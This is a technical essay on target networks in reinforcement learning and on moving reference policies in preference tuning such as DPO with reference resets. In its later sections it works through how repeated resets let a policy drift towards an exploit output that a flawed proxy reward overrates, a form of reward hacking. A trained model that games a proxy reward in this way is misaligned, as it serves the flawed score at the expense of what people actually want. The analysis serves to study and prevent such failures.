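# Slowly moving target networks in reinforcement learning and what they imply for preference tuning

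## Target networks and reference policies: the basic ideas

A target network is a delayed copy of a neural network that is still in training. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has used such copies since 2015 because training often fails when a network computes its own training targets. People who tune language models to human preferences also keep a second network, called the reference policy. It is normally a copy of the model from before tuning, and the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from it. Some recent methods update the reference during training, using the same rules that update target networks. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, describe their version as "similar to a target network in deep Q-learning". The extent of the similarity matters to anyone who relies on the penalty to keep a tuned model near its starting point,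 because a moving reference might limit how fast the model changes without limiting how far it eventually moves.

### Training an estimate on another estimate

In a reinforcement learning problem an agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, over and over. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. (A language model fits the definition, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action.) The action-value function Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ below 1. Values at neighbouring moments have to agree with each other, and the Bellman equation expresses this:

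$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The equation suggests a way to learn without waiting to see all the later rewards. The agent takes one step, observes r and s′, and uses its current estimate of Q(s′, a′) in place of the rewards that follow. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′). Training one value estimate on another in this way is called bootstrapping.

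When Q is a neural network, training can become unstable because the same weights produce both the estimate and its target. *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) reports that the direct approach was unstable in many environments and calls the update "prone to divergence". A standard textbook example has a single weight w. The network values state A at w and state B at 2w, A always leads to B, and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is w = 0. If w starts at 1 and γ = 0.99, the target for A is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Training raises w towards the target, but the target rises too, staying at 1.98 times the current estimate. If the data contain only steps out of A, training never lowers w.

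*The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) attributes the instability to the "deadly triad" of approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from data that another policy generated). The one-weight example has all three. Q-learning, which takes a′ to be the highest-valued action in s′, does have convergence guarantees when a table holds a separate entry for every state and action.

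### Hard updates and soft updates

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used in 2015 to learn Atari games from the screen image, computes its targets with a second set of weights θ⁻. Every K steps the algorithm overwrites these with the live weights θ:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-), \qquad \theta^- \leftarrow \theta \ \text{ every } K \text{ steps}$$

A hard update overwrites the target network with the weights in training every K steps. Between overwrites, the target doesn't depend on the weights in training, so the task is ordinary regression. Weissmann and colleagues describe the procedure as two nested loops. The inner loop runs K steps of gradient descent to approximate one application of the Bellman equation to the frozen copy. The outer loop repeats this, which is value iteration, a classical dynamic programming method.

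Lillicrap and colleagues wanted to control things like robot joints, where actions are continuous quantities and an agent cannot simply compare them all. Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), therefore trains two networks, an actor that picks the action and a critic that estimates its value. It keeps a delayed copy of each, and replaces the periodic overwrite with a small movement at every step:

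$$\theta^- \leftarrow \tau\,\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta^-$$

This rule, called the soft update, makes θ⁻ an exponential moving average (EMA) of the live weights. Their experiments used τ = 0.001. They reasoned that slowly changing targets bring the problem closer to supervised learning, for which robust methods exist. They acknowledged that the delay also slows the spread of new value estimates, but judged that the gain in stability greatly outweighed this. The rule is still in everyday use. For example, *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses τ = 0.005 in its DDPG controller for an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines.

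In the one-weight example, adding a frozen copy makes w grow in steps instead of continuously, but w still diverges. With the copy at w = 1, the target stays at 1.98 and w settles there. The next overwrite raises the target to 1.98 × 1.98, about 3.9, and each later overwrite raises it again. A delayed copy therefore cannot guarantee convergence by itself, and existing proofs of convergence need further assumptions.

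### How long the delay is

If the live weights are fixed, each soft update closes a fraction τ of the gap between the copy and the live network. After k updates, (1 − τ)^k of the gap remains, so its half-life is ln(½)/ln(1 − τ) updates. If the live weights instead move at a steady speed, the gap grows until each update closes it by as much as the live weights move in one step. The copy then trails by the distance the live weights move in about 1/τ steps, and this number of steps is the time constant.

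The values of τ in use vary widely. *How to Scale Your EMA* (Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues, 2023) uses τ = 0.0001 to average an image classifier's weights. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) moves a language model's reference policy much faster, with τ = 0.6, in a method called trust-region DPO.

| τ, applied at every step | 1/τ (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Example |
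|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6,931 | Busbridge and colleagues |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | Lillicrap and colleagues |
| 0.005 | 200 | 138 | *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.76 | Gorbatovski and colleagues |

At τ = 0.6, a single update removes 60% of the gap, and three updates leave about 6% of it. This reference is close to the live model from a step or two earlier. It and the DDPG copy are both moving averages, but their delays differ by a factor of about 600, so we may learn little about one from a result about the other.

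With a hard update every K steps, the target network's lag grows from zero to K steps and then resets, so it averages about K/2. A soft update with τ = 0.001 therefore has the same average lag as a hard update with K of roughly 2,000.

The effect of τ depends on how often the update happens. Moving the copy only every tenth step makes the time constant ten times as long. Batch size matters for a similar reason. Busbridge and colleagues show that when each training step processes κ times as much data, the fraction of the old copy retained per step should change from 1 − τ to (1 − τ)^κ to preserve the training dynamics. Notation also varies between papers. Busbridge and colleagues write 1 − τ as ρ, Zhang and Ba write it as η, and Gorbatovski and colleagues write the fraction moved as α and use τ for the number of steps between hard updates.

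### Averages that feed back and averages that do not

Weight averaging has an older use, which often goes by the same name. Gradient descent on random samples of data never quite settles; its successive weights x₁, x₂, … keep jittering around the optimum. Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990 proposed returning the plain average of all of them as the final answer:

$$\bar{x}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i$$

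Polyak and Juditsky proved in 1992 that, under suitable conditions on the loss and the step sizes, the error of this average shrinks like 1/√k with the best attainable variance. Lakshmanan (2026) sets out this result and its later variants in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) estimate that averaging of this kind cuts the computing time for a suite of standard training tasks by about 15%. In the schemes they tested, the averaged weights "do not influence the updates", so deleting the average partway through would not change the rest of the training run.

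The same cannot be done with a soft-updated target network, because its output enters the loss. Busbridge and colleagues classify uses of moving averages by whether the averaged copy affects the live model. In Polyak–Ruppert averaging, the copy only tracks the live model. When the copy produces training targets for the live model, as in some methods for learning from unlabelled data, the end point of training depends on the averaging rate. The guarantees for Polyak–Ruppert averaging therefore do not carry over to target networks or moving reference policies.

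The terminology makes this distinction easy to miss. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, a page of its teaching material on reinforcement learning, calls the soft target update "polyak averaging". *Two-Tailed Averaging* (2022) notes that the term originally meant the equally weighted average and that practitioners now also use it for an exponential one. The two also weight early iterates differently. In an equally weighted average of k iterates, the first has a share of 1/k, whereas in a soft-updated copy the share of the starting weights decays exponentially. With τ = 0.001, that share is below 0.005% after 10,000 steps.

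### Preference tuning

Preference tuning usually begins with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next steps. The model produces two responses to a prompt x, and a human labeller marks one as better, which gives a preference pair of a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score r(x, y) that fits these choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller picks y_w is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when y_w scores 2 points higher.

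Developers then train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the strength of the penalty on it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy may undergo "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers".

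The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π* back into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best when π = π*. In words, the optimal policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by exp(reward/β). If the reference gives response A a probability of 99% and response B 1%, and B scores one point higher, then with β = 1 the optimum gives B 2.7%. With β = 0.1 it gives B 99.6%. The solution also puts a ceiling on the distance travelled, since KL(π*‖π_ref) can never exceed the range of the rewards divided by β.

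Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues propose, gets round this by solving the equation for the reward, which comes out as β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from their difference. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it:

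$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The expression inside σ is a margin, which measures how much more the live model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference does. At the first step the two models are identical, so every margin is zero. As a pair's margin grows, its weight in the gradient shrinks. This restrains the model's movement away from the reference, but less strongly than the explicit penalty does. If labellers always rank a pair the same way, a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further, so a long DPO run may exceed the limit on distance that the idealised objective sets.

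In practice, the reference policy is the fine-tuned model from which preference tuning starts (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Moving it takes one line of code. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a reference reset, which sets the reference to the current policy after a fixed number of steps. This is the same as a hard update. Zhang and Ba apply the soft update instead.

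### Stability, drift and collapse

Training is stable in the short run if successive steps neither oscillate nor blow up. Drift is how far the current model has moved from the initial one, measured as the KL divergence from the initial model. The penalty measures drift if the reference is fixed, but if the reference moves, it measures the distance to a recent version of the model. That distance can stay small and steady while both versions move away from the initial model, so a stable run can still drift a long way. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore compute the KL divergence from the original fine-tuned model separately, and they argue that a large value is not a problem in itself if the responses improve.

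Collapse has two meanings in this literature. Quality collapse is a sudden loss of quality, such as when a model begins to produce gibberish. Concentration collapse occurs when probability gathers on a few outputs, so that a model gives nearly the same response every time. Either can happen without the other, since a single repeated answer may be a good one. Over-optimisation is a third kind of failure and can be much more gradual. It occurs when the proxy reward, the score that training maximises, keeps rising while the gold reward, a more trusted score held back for checking, falls.

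### A value to match and the centre of a penalty

In value learning, the delayed copy supplies the target that the live network is trained to match. The copy has to move, because otherwise the live network would learn only one step of real reward plus the copy's old estimates of everything after it, and would usually settle on the wrong values. K and τ affect whether training reaches the solution of the Bellman equation and how long it takes, but they don't appear in the solution itself.

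Preference tuning penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref. Information about what people want comes from the reward model or the preference pairs, so tuning can run to completion with the reference frozen. But π_ref is a factor in the formula for the optimal policy, so moving the reference during training changes the policy that the objective favours as well as the path towards it.

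## What is proved about target networks in value learning

Most theorems about target networks are about temporal-difference (TD) learning, which applies the bootstrapped update to one fixed policy and so has no maximum over actions. The guarantees depend on assumptions about the data and the network, and an example with a single weight shows why.

### The deadly triad with a single weight

Take again the states A and B, with values w and 2w, zero rewards, and data that contain only the step from A to B. Each update moves w a fraction a (the step size) of the way to its target 2γw:

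$$w \leftarrow w + a\,(2\gamma w - w) = \left[1 + a(2\gamma - 1)\right] w$$

So w moves away from its correct value, zero, whenever γ is above ½. With γ = 0.9 and a = 0.1, it grows by 8% per step.

Now hold a copy w⁻ fixed for K steps. The target stays at 2γw⁻, and K steps close all but (1 − a)^K of the gap, so one cycle multiplies w by

$$1 + \left[1 - (1-a)^K\right](2\gamma - 1)$$

| Steps between copies | Growth per cycle | Growth after 100 steps | Growth after 1,000 steps |
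|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no delay) | 1.08 | 2,200 | 2.7 × 10³³ |
| 10 | 1.52 | 66 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 1.80 | 1.8 | 357 |

The last run could easily look stable after 100 steps, because it needs about 1,300 steps to grow as much as the run without a copy grows in 100. Soft updates don't prevent the growth either. For every τ above zero, the pair (w, w⁻) has a growing component, and when τ is much smaller than a, its growth rate is about τ(2γ − 1) per step. At τ = 0.001, w eventually doubles roughly every 880 steps.

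Splitting the update into two parts shows what the copy does:

$$a\,(2\gamma w^- - w) = a(2\gamma - 1)\,w \;-\; 2\gamma a\,(w - w^-)$$

The first part is the original runaway growth. The second part pulls w back towards the copy and vanishes each time the copy catches up. Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, also describe target networks as an implicit regulariser, but object that it is inflexible and non-convex. They replace it with an explicit penalty on the network's outputs, whose strength the user can tune.

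Removing any one part of the deadly triad stops the growth in this example. With a table that has separate entries for A and B, changing A's value would not change B's. Without bootstrapping, the training targets would be the actual returns, which are all zero. On-policy data would include the steps out of B, and those push w down.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) generalizes this into the rule that any two of the three are safe together. It cites TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, which bootstrapped with a function approximator but learned from self-play. The rule does not always hold for neural networks. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) points to a 1997 counterexample in which TD with a nonlinear approximator diverges even on-policy. DQN combines all three, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement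 Learning* (2026) calls DQN's target network and store of past experience "practical stabilization mechanisms, not mathematical magic".

### How far off-policy the data can be

Real data seldom leave out B altogether. Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*, analyse a version of the example in which B leads back to itself. Let p be the share of updates made at A. If K is large enough for the regression to finish, w settles where the average squared error over both states is smallest:

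$$w = \frac{2\gamma(2-p)}{4-3p}\; w^-$$

The next copy takes this value, and the process repeats. With p = 1 the factor is 2γ, as before. With p = 0 it is γ, so every cycle brings w closer to zero. The factor passes 1 at p = (4 − 4γ)/(3 − 2γ). Che and colleagues show that at this p, w stays at its starting value, with or without a target network. This p corresponds to a third of the updates being at A for γ = 0.9, but only 4% for γ = 0.99.

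An agent that follows its policy for long enough spends nearly all its time in B, so on-policy data put p close to zero. Lee and He (2019) prove convergence for the general on-policy case in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, assuming that values are linear in a set of non-redundant features and that each sample is drawn independently from the states the policy visits in the long run. Under these assumptions, one cycle is a contraction. The targets from two different copies differ by γ times as much as the copies' predictions do, because the rewards are the same and the discount shrinks the rest. Fitting the features to those targets cannot widen the gap if the fit weights each state by how often the policy visits it. Off-policy data give the wrong weights, so the fit can widen the gap by more than γ narrowed it.

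Lee and He prove that with soft updates, the live weights and the copy converge to the same point with probability one if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and τ shrinks in proportion to them. For hard updates, they bound the error after T cycles by γ^T times the initial error plus the sum of the regression errors from each cycle, each multiplied by γ once for every later cycle. On the order of (1/ε²) ln(1/ε) samples are therefore enough to reach an accuracy of ε.

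The limit is the solution of the projected Bellman equation, the only set of values that the features can represent and that a cycle of updating and refitting leaves unchanged. Plain TD also converges to it under these assumptions, so the theorems show only that the delay does not prevent convergence on-policy, not that it fixes cases where plain TD diverges. In the accompanying simulation of a ten-state problem, soft-updated TD started more slowly than plain TD but later had a smaller error and less variance. Hard updates were harder to tune because reusing the same step sizes in every cycle sometimes made the error fluctuate, so the steps had to shrink from one cycle to the next.

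*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the combined step may not contract when the data is off-policy, and that using a target network does not fix this.

### When a delay turns divergence into convergence

In the one-weight example, plain TD with a small step size diverges at the same values of p as TD with a copy. With several weights, the two methods can diverge under different conditions, because a single TD step may enlarge the error in some direction even though a completed regression would shrink it. In such cases, waiting longer between copies helps.

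Fellows and colleagues make this precise. They treat a target network as something between two older methods, ordinary TD (K = 1) and fitted evaluation, which solves each regression completely before it moves the target. Their analysis uses the Jacobian of the update, the matrix that describes how a small change in the weights before a step changes the weights after it. Let S be the largest factor by which one TD step can multiply the error, F the same for a completed regression, and h the smallest curvature of the regression loss. For small enough steps, one cycle multiplies the expected error by at most

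$$C = q\,S + (1+q)\,F, \qquad q = (1 - a h)^{K-1}$$

and adds some noise. As K grows, q goes to zero and the bound falls towards F. Suppose S = 1.5, so that plain TD may blow up, and F = 0.85. With a = 0.1 and h = 1, C drops below 1 at K = 28. The error then shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the noise, which a smaller step size lowers.

For this to work, the amount of fitting between copies matters more than the number of steps, so the step size a has to stay above zero. If a shrinks towards zero while K stays fixed, the K steps add up to roughly one TD step of size aK, and Fellows and colleagues prove that the copy then makes no difference to whether training converges.

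Their test is Baird's counterexample, published in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a six-state form in which five outer states all lead to one inner state under the policy being evaluated, while the data sample all the states equally. With step size a = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, training diverged at K = 1, 5 and 10, though more slowly as K increased. Ten steps of this size make little progress on the regression. Training converged at K of 500 and above.

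Che and colleagues explain why a delay can stop divergence on Baird's problem but only slow it in the w and 2w example. Baird's problem has more weights than states, so each regression can fit its targets exactly, and a completed cycle then applies the exact Bellman update, which contracts by a factor of γ. They prove that with more weights than distinct data points, training converges for every K above some threshold, provided that values at states outside the data are no larger than the values inside it. In the w and 2w example, data from A alone break this condition because B's value is always twice A's. Updating every state satisfies the condition, as does training on complete trajectories, because every state that supplies a target is then also updated.

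The extra weights alone do not prevent divergence. On Baird's problem, Che and colleagues calculated a long-run convergence factor for several algorithms, where a value above 1 means divergence. It was 1.12 for plain TD and 0.9962 with a target network. Two older methods with convergence guarantees, residual minimisation and gradient TD, had factors of 0.99998 or closer to 1, so they converge far more slowly. Che and colleagues also extend the convergence result to Q-learning, provided the maximum is taken only over actions that appear in the data. All of this is for linear models. The result is suggestive for large neural networks, which often have more weights than data points, but the proof assumes fixed features, and a neural network's features change during training.

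*Learning the Target Network in Function Space* (Asadi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar requirement for a method that trains the target network to reproduce the live network's outputs instead of copying its weights. The proof requires the curvature of the regression loss in the live weights to exceed the loss's sensitivity to the target weights. With data from A alone, this means 1 > 2γ, the same threshold as before.

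### Penalties that restore the contraction

The theorem of Fellows and colleagues assumes F < 1, which means that fitted evaluation is stable. They argue that regularisation can always ensure this without changing the fixed points of TD. Their regulariser, which includes a penalty on the gap between live and target weights, vanishes when the two are equal.

The w and 2w example contradicts the word "always". Any linear term that vanishes at w = w⁻ leaves the combined update at (2γ − 1)w. If the regularised loss has curvature h, the regression then settles at

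$$w = \left[1 + \frac{2\gamma - 1}{h}\right] w^-$$

The factor exceeds 1 for every positive h. A stronger penalty brings it closer to 1, which slows the growth further but never stops it. A negative h can make the factor small enough, but gradient descent then diverges from the regression's solution, and the main theorem of Fellows and colleagues excludes that case. Their guarantee therefore covers problems like Baird's but not this one.

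A penalty with a fixed centre, by contrast, can make the update contract. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) uses ridge regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights and so pulls them towards zero. With a ridge weight λ, the regression in the example settles at 2γw⁻/(1 + λ). The update from w⁻ to this value contracts when λ exceeds 2γ − 1, which is 0.8 for γ = 0.9.

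Their general theorem concerns soft updates with a τ that shrinks faster than the step size. The target is then almost stationary, so the live weights can converge to the ridge regression solution for it. If the map from target weights to that solution is a contraction, both sets of weights converge to the map's unique fixed point. The proof also limits the size of the weights at two places in the target update, but the limits are so large that they rarely take effect. The theorem covers off-policy evaluation and Q-learning with linear features. For Q-learning, it allows the policy that collects the data to change during training, whereas most earlier proofs kept that policy fixed.

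To guarantee the contraction, Zhang and colleagues require the features to be small relative to √λ, and they remark that rescaling the features easily achieves this. But rescaling is another way of regularising more, because halving every feature doubles the weights needed for the same predictions, so the same λ penalises those predictions four times as heavily.

Strong enough ridge regularisation makes off-policy evaluation converge even without a target network. Zhang and colleagues could not find a similar argument for Q-learning, where the maximum over actions complicates the update. With a target network, the regression for the live weights is well behaved for any value of the ridge coefficient λ. In their experiments on Baird's problem, the target network converged even at λ = 0, while the standard algorithms diverged with mild ridge regularisation and without a target network. They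 left open the question of when λ can be zero. Che and colleagues partly answered it with a two-state example in which λ cannot be zero.

### How often to copy

Tabular Q-learning avoids the question of whether the outer step contracts, because a table can store any set of targets exactly. This lets Weissmann and colleagues study the choice of K by itself. Let Eₙ be the largest error anywhere in the table at the start of cycle n. An exact Bellman step would reduce it to at most γEₙ. The inner loop only approximates that step from samples, with an expected error eₙ, so

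$$\mathbb{E}\left[E_{n+1}\right] \le \gamma E_n + e_n$$

This inequality holds for any inner optimiser. For stochastic gradient descent with step sizes that decay like 1/k within each cycle, they prove that eₙ is at most (√c₁ Eₙ + √c₂)/√Kₙ, where Kₙ is the length of the cycle and the constants depend on the problem. Halving this bound on the inner error, with Eₙ fixed, requires a cycle four times as long.

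A short cycle therefore leaves a large error floor, while a long cycle spends many samples on one factor of γ. A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Set γ = 0.9, E₀ = 10 and eₙ = 1/√Kₙ, and allow 100,000 steps in total:

| Schedule | Number of cycles | Final error bound |
|---|---|---|
| K = 100 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| K = 1,667 | 60 | 0.26 |
| K = 10,000 | 10 | 3.55 |
| K growing from about 27 to 6,800 | 80 | 0.18 |

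At K = 100, the bound reaches its floor early, and most of the run does nothing to improve it. At K = 10,000, the inner loops are accurate, but the initial error is multiplied by 0.9 only ten times, which leaves 35% of it. The best constant K is close to 1,700, and the growing schedule does about 30% better than that with the same number of steps.

The growing schedule wins because later cycles shrink early mistakes. An inner error in cycle j reaches the end of an N-cycle run multiplied by γ^(N−1−j), so accuracy is worth little at the start and a great deal at the end. The best schedule minimises the total number of steps, ΣKⱼ, for a given final error, Σγ^(N−1−j)/√Kⱼ. Setting the derivatives equal gives

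$$K_j \propto \gamma^{\frac{2}{3}(N-1-j)}$$

Each cycle should thus be γ^(−2/3) times as long as the one before, or about 7% longer when γ = 0.9. The full theorem replaces γ with (1 + γ)/2, since the inner error also depends on Eₙ and offsets part of the contraction. This lowers the growth to about 3.5% per cycle.

Weissmann and colleagues then count the samples needed to bring the expected largest error below ε. They assume bounded rewards and a probability of at least ξ, at every step, of updating any given state–action pair. With the best constant K the number is of order

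$$\frac{\log\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}}{\xi^2 (1-\gamma)^4\, \varepsilon^2 \log\frac{2}{1+\gamma}}$$

and with geometrically growing K it is of order

$$\frac{1}{\xi^2 (1-\gamma)^5\, \varepsilon^2}$$

When γ is close to 1, 1/log(2/(1 + γ)) is about 2/(1 − γ), so the two results differ only by the logarithm in the first numerator. Both require many samples. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the second bound by 100,000. Even with uniform exploration, the number of samples grows with the square of the number of state–action pairs.

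The logarithmic saving is modest, but these are worst-case bounds, and the practical difference can be larger. In a small grid world with 52 state–action pairs, Weissmann and colleagues compared the growing schedule with constant K of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 over 50 random seeds. The error plateaued early with the shorter constant cycles and fell slowly throughout with the longest. With the growing schedule, it fell quickly and kept falling. The best constant K also depends on the final accuracy wanted, which users seldom know in advance. The paper therefore outlines an alternative that copies the weights whenever the inner regression reaches a set accuracy.

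These results cover values stored in a table and plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser that most deep learning uses, is left to future work. Using a table also removes the danger that the first example illustrates. If the outer step multiplies the error by 1.8, a longer and more accurate inner loop only brings the result closer to that 1.8-fold increase.

### A fixed point worth reaching

Every proof above either assumes that the outer step is a contraction or adds something to make it one. Contraction guarantees that training converges, but the values it converges to can still be poor.

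With linear features and on-policy data, the error of the TD solution is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, with states weighted by how often the policy visits them. Che and colleagues prove a bound with a factor of 2/(1 − γ) for over-parameterised models with full coverage, measuring error by its largest value at any state. At γ = 0.99 the factors are 100 and 200, so these bounds are useful only if the features fit well.

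Such a bound need not exist when the data are off-policy. Zhang and colleagues examine a two-state problem from Kolter in which the features can represent the true values almost perfectly. As the share of data from one state approaches about 0.71, the error of the TD solution grows without limit. In their calculation, ridge weights of 0.02 and 0.03 removed this spike, but a weight of 0.01 did not.

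Ridge regularisation can also make training converge to a bad answer. If the step from A to B has a reward of −0.8 and γ = 0.9, the correct weight is w = 1, since B is then worth 2 and −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1. When the data contain only this step, training with a target network and λ = 1 converges, because the outer factor is 1.8/2 = 0.9, but the limit is w = −4. In general the limit is −0.8/(λ − 0.8), which is negative whenever training converges, so an untrained weight of zero would be closer to the correct value. This is consistent with the error bound of Zhang and colleagues, which grows without limit as the rarest state–action pair disappears from the data.

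Changing the copying schedule cannot correct such an answer, because the data, the features and any fixed penalty determine where the outer step leads. In value learning, the Bellman equation at least defines the right answer, so the limit can be compared with it. Updating a reference policy also creates an outer step, from one reference to the next, but no Bellman equation defines where that sequence should end.

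## What theory predicts when the reference policy moves

A reference reset starts a new round of tuning, with the model from the last round as the new reference. If every round runs to its optimum, an exact formula gives each new reference from the previous one. Only approximate results exist for soft updates made before training finishes, but they give the same end point.

### How resets add up

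Keep the reward r and the penalty strength β the same throughout. Each round multiplies the probabilities of its reference by exp(r/β), up to normalisation, so after k rounds

$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}\, e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{k r/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta/k}\right)$$

The last expression is also the optimum of a single round from the initial model with penalty strength β/k. For example, ten rounds at β = 0.5 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.05. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives this equivalence in an appendix. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtain the same formula for image generators in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* and call the effect "accumulated tilting".

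The initial model π₀ stays in the formula as a constant factor, while the exponent on the reward grows with every round. Probability therefore concentrates on the outputs with the highest proxy reward among those that π₀ could produce at all, and nothing in the recursion pulls the policy back towards π₀.

The KL divergence of that limit from the initial model is −ln of the top-scoring outputs' total probability under the initial model. Outputs with equal rewards keep their initial proportions, since each round multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If a maths reward gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every other, the limit is therefore the initial model restricted to its correct answers. A model that starts at 25% accuracy on a problem would end at a KL divergence of ln 4, about 1.4, from its starting point. The divergence is large when the top-scoring outputs were rare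 under the initial model, as an exploit absent from the reward model's training data is likely to be.

### Three outputs, one of them an exploit

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001 under the initial model. Their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 1.5, and β = 0.5. C scores highest only because of a flaw in the proxy reward, and its gold reward is 0. The gold rewards of A and B equal their proxy rewards, so the mean gold reward is the probability of A.

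Each round multiplies A by e² and C by e³, so the ratio of C to A after k rounds is e^k/600.

| Rounds solved | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | KL from the previous reference | KL from the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.60 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 91.4% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 97.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 91.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 1.04 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
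| 6 | 59.8% | 0.0% | 40.2% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| 7 | 35.4% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.32 | 0.12 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.49 | 0.02 | 6.62 |

The resets help for the first two rounds, because A takes probability from B. After that the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is over-optimisation. C overtakes A at round 7 and holds about 97% of the probability at round 10, so the run also ends in concentration collapse. The penalty acts on the KL from the previous reference, which never exceeds 0.12 after the first round.

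With a fixed reference and the same β, the policy would stay at the one-round row however long training continued. A fixed reference with β = 0.05 would take the policy directly to the ten-round row, so a small β can do as much damage as many resets. With a fixed reference, developers choose the final distance when they choose β, whereas with resets it also depends on the length of the run.

Raising β delays the crossover but does not prevent it. C overtakes A after β ln(600)/0.5 rounds, or 12.8β, which is 6.4 rounds at β = 0.5 and 64 at β = 5. Making C rarer also has little effect. At β = 0.5, making it a thousand times rarer delays the crossover by only seven rounds.

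### When rounds stop early

Real training solves each round only approximately. A policy π falls short of the maximum objective by β KL(π‖π*), where π* is the exact solution, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also shows. At β = 0.5, a policy 0.01 below the maximum therefore has a KL divergence of only 0.02 from π*.

Stopping each round much earlier slows the drift but doesn't change its limit. If each round completes only a fraction f of the change in log-probabilities, the exponent becomes fkr/β. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, derive the same β/k rule and compare it with eight rounds of training a 9-billion-parameter model. In that training, f was close to 1 for β of 1.5 and above but about a third at β = 0.375. They attribute the shortfall to limited training steps and samples.

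A larger obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reward C directly only after sampling it, whereas the formula raises C's probability in the first round whether or not the model ever produces it. At a probability of 0.001, about 99% of batches of eight responses contain no C. Its probability might still rise because the network generalises from similar outputs, but the table's timetable assumes that training finds C at once. Zhu and colleagues mention the same weakness in their method, which has little to learn from if the pretrained model rarely shows a desired behaviour.

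The recursion also applies to idealised DPO, where labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and the data cover all outputs, because the DPO loss then has the same optimum as the penalised objective. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns every margin to zero, and a second pass over the same pairs builds the margins up again. Although the pairs contain no new information about what people want, the policy moves twice as far in log-probability as it did after one pass.

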